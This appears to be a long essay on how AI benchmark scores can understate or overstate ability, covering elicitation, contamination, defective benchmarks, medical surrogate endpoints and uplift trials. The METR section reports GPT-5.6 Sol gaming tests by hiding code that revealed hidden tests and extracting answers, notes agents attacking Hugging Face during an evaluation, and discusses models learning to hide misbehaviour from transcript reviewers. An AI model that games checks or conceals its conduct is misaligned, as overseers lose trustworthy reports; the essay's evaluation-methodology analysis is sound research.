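| 74 | 6 of 6 | 47 to 271 |
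| 126 | 4 of 4 | 154 to 249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, about 7%. But all ten attempts at problems 74 and 126 succeeded, which would be almost impossible if every attempt had a 7% chance. With these budgets, the model could clearly solve some problems but not most of them. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among the six solutions to problem 74, and three among the four to problem 126.

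The 172 failures don't prove that the model can't solve the 56 problems. Testers tried each problem about three times on average. If the model had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, which is the observed rate for problems 548 and 571, it would fail all three attempts about 30% of the time.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps Astra's score at 3% because the additional attempts did not follow the fixed protocol. This is the right rule for comparing models, since the other four did not get extra attempts, but five solutions is the better lower bound on what Astra can do. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced two and a half times as many solutions as the benchmark run, which cost about $20,000.

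Even the 3% score depends on the prices used to calculate Astra's spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. Astra also solved problem 1 in the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom removed that solution from the score because it cost 405 dollars at the real prices. If OpenAI had charged the same for both models, the run would have counted as three solutions. The budget display was also wrong, showing about 160 dollars when Astra had spent 300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the model might have worked differently with the correct figure.

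The benchmark may also understate mathematical ability because a model has to translate its argument into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, about distances between points, was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the argument relied on. A model could find such a proof but score zero because it couldn't write the proof in Lean.

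People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. These solutions show how quickly "unsolved within 300 dollars" can stop being a useful guide to what AI can solve, though they are not evidence of what Astra could do with more money.

### Estimating the remaining gap

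Evaluators can estimate how much a score understates a model's ability by improving the test set-up and measuring how much the score changes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a starting set-up for a related benchmark of open problems, with a Python tool, a command line, web search, up to one million tokens (word fragments) of output, and four runs per problem. Epoch AI also hopes to copy the techniques behind recent mathematical discoveries by AI and share the results. Publishing a baseline lets other people measure how much a better set-up adds.

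Diminishing gains from adding more of one resource don't show that a model is near its limit. On ARC-AGI-3, raising Astra's effort step by step from medium to maximum in the Standard harness added 16.2 points, then 4.5, then 3.4. Extending that curve would have put the ceiling somewhere in the mid-60s, but a different way of handling memory took the score above 98%.

Evaluators can also plot the score against the budget. The cheapest solutions to the five Erdős problems cost 47, 154, 363, 405 and 617 dollars. With a cap of 200 dollars per attempt, Astra would have solved two of them at least once. It would have solved four with a cap of 500 dollars and all five with a cap of 700 dollars. These figures slightly overstate the model's performance because they use the cheapest successful attempt at each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions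 grows with the budget and the number of attempts. For a dangerous task, evaluators would extend the curve to the largest budget a plausible attacker might have, and trust it less the further it went beyond their own spending.

A curve can't reveal a technique that nobody has tried, so evaluators could also give skilled people several weeks to get the best result they can, with tools and model versions that attackers lack. If they fail, that is good evidence that less skilled attackers with less time would fail too, though the evidence weakens as new techniques appear. A developer that serves a model over the internet can then retest and restrict it, but one that has published the weights can't take them back.

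A safety margin has to cover any remaining uncertainty about the gap between a model's score and what it can do, and some companies' safety policies include one in some form. Suppose a regulator wants to restrict models that can succeed at a dangerous task half the time, and expects better elicitation after the test to multiply the odds of success by four. The regulator should then restrict any model that scores above 20%. OpenAI's two settings multiplied Sol's odds on ARC-AGI-3 by about four, if scores on it are treated as success rates. Project Naptime's harness multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's odds by about 46, and a margin of that size would lower the cut-off to 2%. A margin that wide would restrict many harmless models, so evaluators have a practical reason to elicit well before the test rather than allow for poor elicitation after it.

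## Why a score can overstate what a model can do

A score no longer sets a lower bound on a model's ability if the model saw the answers in training or cheated. It can also be too high because the model found a shortcut to a high score, or because its developer reported the best of many runs or trained the model narrowly for one test. Faulty questions can make a score too high or too low.

### Test questions in the training data

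Language models learn from text collected across the internet, which includes the questions and answers of many benchmarks. Researchers call this overlap "contamination". Bean, Hafner and colleagues consider it "basically inevitable" in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, even if nobody trains on a test deliberately, because such large collections are hard to clean.

The effect of contamination can be small. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) checked 513 MMLU questions, judged 13.8% of them contaminated, and estimated that this raised scores by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the subject area.

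On some tests, though, contamination could account for most of the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four base models, which have learned only to continue text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, let it keep writing after its answer, and looked for other questions from the same test. They counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with any options and the reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and even reproduced the misspelling "examble". The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with no credit for leaked questions. (GSM8K, in the table, is a set of school arithmetic problems.)

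| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

When recited problems earn no credit, ERNIE drops from first place to last. This adjustment can understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve some of the problems it recited. On HumanEval its score falls from 100% to under 4%, which is surely too low. But the adjustment can also be too lenient, since it misses questions that a model learned but didn't recite. On HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough checks, only 6% were counted as leaked, presumably because the reference solutions differ. The recitations are strong evidence that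 ERNIE had seen the tests, but they don't show how well it would have done otherwise.

Models that act as agents can also recall hidden marking rules. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets tasks in a computer terminal and marks them with tests the model can't see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When researchers asked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included four vocal ranges that appear only in the hidden tests. Vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so the model may have guessed them. But an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, against 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose earlier study the researchers were replicating, found that the newer model kept applying a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain as guessing.

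Nobody has a dependable way to detect contamination. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) found that suspicious gains varied from model to model, so readers can't correct for them by subtracting a standard amount from every score, and two similar scores may deserve very different levels of confidence.

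### Shortcuts and training towards the test

A model can also gain marks from accidental features of a test. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites work by Gupta and co-authors in which changing the order of the answer options lowered accuracy on MMLU by up to 13%, a change that would not have affected a model that simply knew the answers. Language models used as judges can also reward presentation. Studies cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* found that they favour longer answers and respond to citations and formatting, whether or not the content is correct.

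Developers can raise a score without using the test questions by training on similar problems or on the expected answer format, a practice nicknamed "benchmaxxing". To look for it, Lo and Lo built MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. Testing a model known not to have trained for the originals would help separate the two causes. Both models kept most of their scores on the altered tasks, so they have a good deal of real programming skill.

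### The top score among several

The best score in a group is usually too high even if everybody plays fair, because the winner tends to have been lucky as well as good. If scores and abilities follow normal distributions, the expected true ability of a model with score $X$ is

$$E[T \mid X] = \mu + \rho\,(X-\mu)$$

Here $T$ is the score the model would average over many equivalent tests, $\mu$ is the group's average score, and $\rho$ is the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that comes from real differences between models.

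Suppose ten models average 60 points, their true abilities have a standard deviation of 6, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 3. Their scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{36+9} \approx 6.7$, and true ability accounts for $36/(36+9) = 0.8$ of the variance. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 70.3 here. The expected true ability of the top-scoring model is $60 + 0.8 \times 10.32 \approx 68.3$, two points below its score.

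Leading models are closer together in ability, which makes the problem worse. If their true abilities have a standard deviation of only 2 and the errors stay the same size, reliability drops to 0.31. The top scorer of ten then appears to be 5.5 points above average but is only 1.7 above. If two models are picked at random, the one with the higher score is truly better 69% of the time, compared with 85% in the more varied group.

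Reporting the best of many runs is an extreme case, because runs of a single model differ only by chance. The reliability among them is therefore zero, and the formula's estimate for the best run is the average of all the runs. If runs vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten will be about three points too high. Repeated attempts at one task are different, because they can help an attacker succeed.

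Readers often can't tell how a developer arrived at a score. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers publish very little about the harness, prompts or sampling behind their results. Marie thinks the reality is more complicated than a reader would gather from the published figures alone. In early September 2026, such a reader might have concluded that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better than GPT-6 at programming as an agent, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind.

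### When optimisation changes what a score means

Training towards a test changes the relation between score and ability. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *EsoLang-Bench* gives as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Selecting the model with the highest score leaves that relation unchanged, and a second test will usually show if the score was due to luck.

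Suppose the developers of the first ten models train them towards the test. This adds an average of 5 points to their scores, with a standard deviation of 4, and the gain is unrelated to ability.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60 | 65 |
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Share of variance due to ability | 80% | 59% |
| Average top score | 70.3 | 77.0 |
| Formula's estimate of that model's ability | 68.3 | 75.2 |
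| Its actual ability, on average | 68.3 | 67.1 |

Training for the test adds points on every run, which makes the score more reliable but a worse guide to ability. The top score is now ten points too high, and the formula removes less than two of them. The winner is also a slightly weaker model than before, because ranking by score now partly rewards whoever trained hardest for the test. Rerunning the test wouldn't correct this, nor would it correct for contamination or cheating.

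### Defective questions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports. A model is given the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers screen out unfair problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, from February 2026, of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

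In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests used a function called "get_annotation", which the problem never mentioned, so a fix that gave the function any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the problem didn't describe. For example, one problem described one bug, but its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

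These faults lower scores. About 82 of the 500 problems were defective, so a model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, which left little room for legitimate progress.

The same audit found contamination, which raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns to see what they could recall. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact human fix to one problem, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its solution when given only the task's ID.

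The errors from faulty tests and from contamination don't cancel out. A test that requires a name the problem doesn't state fails a capable model that hasn't seen the original fix and passes one that has, so faulty tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. The net error is unknown because OpenAI gives examples of recall but no rate. The review was also more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient, because the engineers reviewed only problems that o3 often failed, and lenient tests would mostly be among the problems that models pass.

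OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%).

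If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, but a score of 80.3% means passing about 587. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, but the reviewers gave this as the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the first count and 69 by the engineers' count. The other passes could come from lucky guesses, remembered solutions, or unclear tasks that reviewers wrongly called broken.

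Errors in mathematics benchmarks mostly push scores down. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that, after a fuller check, the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original set in total. Scores then rose for all models, while their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A model is unlikely to match a wrong answer in the answer key by chance, so one that often does has probably been exposed to the key.

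### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) encountered cheating when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a time horizon from how often a model completes tasks of different lengths. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

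| How METR treats a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two higher figures are extrapolations well beyond the longest tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer tasks. These should help extend the range the test can measure but should not reduce the cheating.

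A model's score can depend heavily on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 4 honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 6. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the testers leave those tasks out, and 70% if it counts as success. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, but a model may well cheat most on the tasks that are hardest to solve honestly. In Sol's case, leaving out the tasks it cheated on also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

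METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which together led it to believe that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. That judgement is reasonable but depends partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

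Counting cheating as failure is right if the aim is to find out whether a model can do the work. A company that wants a working program can't use a stolen answer key. But the rule can understate ability, because a model that cheats may also have been able to solve the task honestly, and the testers don't find out whether it could, just as when a model refuses.

Cheating can also be evidence of a skill the test wasn't meant to measure. Extracting hidden code from a test environment may take real skill, and the same skill is useful for breaking into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The skill required depends on the security flaw, since any model can read an unprotected answer file. How often a model cheats also reflects its tendency to cheat, and METR believes that the prompt and the wording of the tasks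 affect this. Evaluators would do better to report honest successes and cheating separately, assess how difficult each exploit was, then fix the flaws and rerun those tasks.

### Private, fresh and altered questions

Keeping questions private is the most obvious remedy for contamination. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index of model capabilities in October so that 60% of it depends on private tests or withheld answers. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model grew from 3 points to 12. Contamination of the old tests might explain some of that increase, but the company also changed which skills the index covers. In a smaller revision, the company removed public and saturated questions from its own knowledge test, added new ones and fixed ambiguous ones. Scores fell by only 2 points on average, which suggests less inflation.

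Private questions can still leak during testing, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can see every question an evaluator sends. TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa* reports a pseudonymous user's claim that the Chinese company MiniMax collected questions from that same knowledge test in this way. The user changed one question so that it had a different answer, and only MiniMax's new model gave the old answer. But that question came from the public part of the test, so the result is not evidence that anyone collected the private questions, and the claim remains unproven.

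Keeping a benchmark private also makes its errors harder for outsiders to find. The faulty problems in FrontierMath remained until its owner checked them. A developer may also have access to a private benchmark. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

Fresh questions avoid the need for secrecy, at least at first. *EsoLang-Bench* reports that some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k, a new set of problems that Zhang and colleagues modelled on GSM8K. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model whose output seemed to reflect hidden rules from Terminal-Bench 4.0, has the highest score on that benchmark, 67%, according to Artificial Analysis. On the new Terminal-Bench-Science it scores only 34%, while GPT-6 Astra gets 63%. The new tasks are scientific, so Kimi may just be weaker at science. New questions are also expensive to write, have to match the old ones in difficulty,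 and stop being fresh once developers have seen them.

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. Bean and colleagues recommend changes that people could mostly handle easily, such as adding digits to the numbers in a mathematics problem or swapping unimportant details. This can expose memorised answers, but developers can also train models on altered versions, and none of these methods fixes a question that is marked incorrectly.

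### Reading the transcripts

Reviewers can also read through the steps a model took to reach an answer. This is how METR identified Sol's exploits and how OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 remembered a later software release, neither of which the score would have shown. The method requires records of the model's actions and, ideally, its unedited reasoning, which outside evaluators seldom get. Automatic judges make it practical on a large scale, but they make some mistakes. Reviewers can also miss a remembered answer, because a model can use one without mentioning it.

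Transcript review works less well if models learn to hide what they are doing. METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, and from OpenAI's practice of not training the model against its written reasoning. Such training would give the model a reason to conceal its intentions. If a later model showed far less cheating, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection instead of stopping. METR thinks evaluators can't tell which has happened with ordinary pre-release tests, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

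## How a proxy is checked against outcomes

To learn whether a score predicts anything outside the test, evaluators have to compare it with outcomes they measure separately. Transcripts can only reveal how the model earned the score. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) conclude in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* that evaluators rarely make this comparison. One of their 28 examples is a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, which did well in internal checks and then missed 67% of sepsis cases. They were collecting failures, so their examples don't show how common failure is.

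### The procedure

Suppose the claim is that a model's virology score predicts how much it helps novices in a laboratory. A sound check has seven steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough that it could turn out false, for example that ten more points on the test go with at least five more successes per hundred novices.
2. Choose a criterion that covers the outcome. If the trial tests only one easy laboratory technique, it leaves out much of what matters, a fault that Salaudeen and colleagues list as criterion deficiency.
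3. Collect the criterion independently of the proxy. Graders who know a model's score may mark its novices more generously.
4. Fix the analysis in advance, including how to count refusals and people who drop out.
5. Test the prediction on models that nobody used to build the proxy.
6. Compare the proxy with a simpler predictor, such as the model's release date.
7. Repeat the check on later models.

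*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) applies the third and sixth steps to AI agents that fix software. A judge rates the steps an agent took, and the paper measures how much that rating adds to what a developer already knows from the run's cost and whether it appeared to succeed. Further runs of the code, using a reference solution hidden from the judge, determine the true outcome.

### A proxy that improved while patients died

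Medicine has the longest experience with such checks. A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory measurement or physical sign that a drug trial uses in place of an outcome patients care about, such as death. The best-known failure involves irregular heartbeats, which are associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats well, and American regulators approved them for severe cases. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took the drugs, although nobody had tested whether they saved lives (Fleming and DeMets, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, 1996).

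The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs reduced deaths among people who had survived a heart attack. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and randomised only the 1,727 whose irregular heartbeats the drugs suppressed. The proxy had therefore improved in everyone who was randomised. Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial.

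Irregular heartbeats do predict death. The mistake was to infer that suppressing them would prevent it.

### Prentice's criteria and comparisons across trials

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a surrogate can replace the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect on it:

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

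Here $T$ is the true outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the treatment. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, also knowing the treatment should not improve the forecast of the true outcome. Irregular heartbeats failed this condition as a surrogate for survival in CAST. Patients taking the drugs died more often despite having fewer irregular heartbeats, so the drugs must have affected survival in some other way.

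The first condition is easy to check, but the second is hard to check because a trial would have to show that no other effect remains. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

Statisticians later turned to comparing many trials. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe two measures. One is how well the surrogate predicts the outcome for individual patients. The other, the trial-level R-squared, is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. If drugs that lower blood pressure more also prevent more deaths, the trial-level R-squared is high. Researchers can also calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would let them predict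 a benefit in the outcome.

This approach needs many trials of similar treatments, and *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) warns that researchers seldom have enough. It also warns against using a surrogate from one class of drugs to judge another. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart disease, but a form of hormone replacement therapy lowered cholesterol and increased heart disease. Evidence against a treatment can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

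### From drugs to AI models

In AI, the equivalent of a treatment is a change to a model, such as extra training. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, distinguishes a test that ranks different models correctly from one whose changes predict changes in outcomes. A test can do the first and fail at the second. In this invented example, novices try a laboratory task with each of six models:

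| | Test scores of the three models | Novices who succeed with each |
|---|---|---|
| Older generation | 35, 40, 45 | 10% |
| Newer generation | 65, 70, 75 | 30% |

Across the six models, scores and success rates correlate at 0.96, but within either generation, models that score ten points higher do not succeed more often. A developer who raised a new model's score from 65 to 75 would not have made it more helpful.

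A correlation across models between the proxy score and the help that novices get is useful for guessing how dangerous a new model is, provided that its developer made it in much the same way as the earlier ones. But if a developer removes virology papers from the training data, the score falls, and the developer claims the model is now safer, evaluators need evidence that changes which lower the score also lower the help that novices get before they accept the claim.

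Fleming and DeMets give four reasons why surrogates fail, and all four probably have counterparts in AI. A score may rise because the model has learned the test's format, without the model becoming more useful to anyone. It may rise because the model knows more, even though novices still fail because they lack manual skill. A video interface may help novices a lot without changing the score on a written test. Extra training may also have a harmful side effect, such as making the model's advice harder to follow.

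Schultzberg tried the trial-level check on 183 changes to headlines from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. After correction for noise, the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks. Both quantities were measured fairly precisely, so noise can't explain the weak relationship. But a clear headline may give readers less reason to click, so the score was poorly matched to the outcome. Better-matched tests might do much better.

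### How many models a check needs

Most checks of AI proxies against outcomes use too few models to establish much. The usual way to find the uncertainty in a correlation $r$ from $n$ models is to convert it to $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For ten models and a correlation of 0.6, $z$ is 0.69 and its standard error is 0.38. The 95% interval for $z$ runs from −0.05 to 1.43, which converts back to correlations from −0.05 to 0.89, so the proxy could be anything from worthless to excellent.

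| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

Evaluators need about 20 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 at the usual 5% significance level. This calculation assumes the models are unrelated, so variants of the same model add less evidence.

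The number of people tested also matters. If 25 novices use each model and about 30% succeed, each success rate has a standard error of 9 percentage points. If the models' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, a true correlation of 0.8 between score and success would appear as about 0.59. Testing ten models even this imprecisely would take 250 novices, plus a control group.

Existing studies are much smaller. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks. Four don't give the number of participants, and the largest of the other five had 100. A similar list in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes laboratory studies with eight and ten participants.

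Statisticians can correct for noise by estimating its variance and subtracting it. In Schultzberg's main example, a true R-squared of 0.6 is measured as 0.24 before correction. But the correction is imprecise. In simulations with a true R-squared of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the corrected figure was typically off by 0.17, even with 200 cases.

### Why frontier models give low correlations

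The narrow range of scores among leading models weakens a proxy's correlation with an outcome, just as it weakens correlations between tests, even if the proxy works as well as before. If $u$ is the standard deviation of scores in the narrow group divided by that in the full group, and the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation in the narrow group is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

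A correlation of 0.6 between a proxy and an outcome drops to 0.35 when scores vary half as much, and to 0.18 when they vary a quarter as much. Detecting a correlation of 0.35 takes about 60 models, compared with about 20 for a correlation of 0.6, and there are unlikely to be 60 frontier models at any one time.

The slope of the line doesn't change when only the leading models are compared. If ten more points on the test go with five more successes per hundred novices among all models, they also go with five more among the leading ones. A low correlation at the frontier is therefore only weak evidence against a proxy, and evaluators should report the slope and the typical size of the errors along with the correlation.

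Evaluators can widen the range by including older, weaker models in the trial. This makes the slope easier to estimate, but it assumes that one line fits every generation. In the invented example above, fitting one line to both generations would have produced a steep slope that existed in neither.

### Choosing the outcome

Evaluators have several kinds of outcome to choose from, and none is good in every respect. Roughly, they compare as follows:

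| Criterion | Cost | Delay | Realism | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised uplift trial | High | Weeks to months | Real people, safe task | Volunteers may differ from attackers |
| Expert judgement | Low | Days | Low | Experts may misjudge what novices find hard |
| Realistic simulation | Medium | Days to weeks | High for computer work, low for manual work | Simulations leave out obstacles |
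| Field data | Medium | Months to years | High | People choose whether to use AI |
| Incident records | Low | Years | Highest | Many incidents go unreported |

An uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Access to the model is assigned at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, but keeping them comparable is difficult in practice. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such studies about the difficulties, which include models that change during the study and a baseline that shifts as ordinary tools improve.

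Incident records come closest to measuring actual harm, but an absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety. If 300 people tried to misuse a model and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). Usually nobody knows how many people tried, so even this limit can't be calculated.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions in an uplift trial: people alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether people using the model contributed anything or just passed on its answer. Their main measure is the uplift ratio, $U$, which is performance with the model divided by performance without it. They want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement.

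The size of the trial depends largely on that smallest effect. If 10% of people succeed unaided, detecting a rise to 50% takes about 28 people per group, but detecting a rise to 20% takes about 325. A trial designed to detect a fivefold effect could therefore easily miss a doubling. The ratio is also unreliable when unaided success is rare. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds unaided, as a sign that the model has given people a new capability. But if the true unaided success rate is 10%, a control group of eight has a 43% chance of no successes. A single success in the other group would then make the ratio infinite.

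*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects this approach. After a trial run of its protocol with volunteers, it concludes that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. It recommends describing in detail how the model changes what people do. Such descriptions can show where novices get stuck, which a success rate can't, but evaluators who want to validate a proxy still need numbers to judge how worrying a ten-point rise in a test score is.

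### Matching safe tasks to dangerous ones

No trial can ethically ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so researchers use stand-in tasks. They then need to know whether help with the safe task predicts help with the dangerous one. To find out, Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how similar the two tasks are. In their example, each task gets 18 ratings, covering the thinking, knowledge and resources it requires, and risks such as how many people it could affect. A formula that weights each rating turns the two sets into a similarity score.

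Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to find how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other. The main text suggests that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks that weren't used to fit the prediction. The appendix requires only a correlation of at least 0.25, which means explaining about 6% of the variation.

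In Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example, designing a protocol to make a harmless protein stands in for planning how to acquire materials that could be used in a weapon. The two tasks have a similarity of 0.78, which the formula converts to an 88% probability that the proxy is valid. But the two numbers that link similarity to validity are illustrative assumptions. With those numbers, even two tasks with zero similarity would have a 68% chance of being a valid pair, so the 88% is not evidence for this proxy. The tasks also differ most in their risk ratings, with potential scale rated 0.2 for the harmless protein and 0.8 for the weapons material.

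Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs empirical validation. Researchers could start by testing it on pairs of safe tasks, such as growing two harmless viruses. If similarity predicted which pairs gave matching results, the method would deserve some trust for dangerous tasks too. This evidence would be incomplete, because the dangerous task itself can never be run, and the features that make it dangerous may also make it hard.

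### When results arrive too late

Uplift trials can take many weeks, so their results may apply to models that developers have already replaced. METR (2026) describes a biology trial during which four new frontier models came out. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR adds that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

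The objection is stronger against reassuring results than worrying ones. If a trial finds that a model helps novices very little, a better model may soon make that finding obsolete. But if it finds that a model helps a lot, later models from the same developer will probably help at least as much, unless they refuse more often.

Vaccaro and colleagues also reply that old trials can calibrate cheaper tests. They propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

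$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

Each $BM$ is a benchmark score and each $\beta$ is a weight estimated from past trials. A developer could then forecast a new model's uplift within days, and run a trial only as a spot check or when the forecast crossed a set limit. This works like the proxy means test, with trials in place of the household survey.

Fitting an equation that predicts uplift from several benchmark scores would need far more trials than exist. With ten trials and five benchmarks, the equation would on average explain 56% of the variation in uplift even if the scores were random numbers, which is why the fifth step of the procedure requires models that were not used for fitting. The weights would also become less accurate over time. Researchers could check for this by including one old model in every new trial, which would show whether results had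 changed because of the new models or because of the participants and the task.

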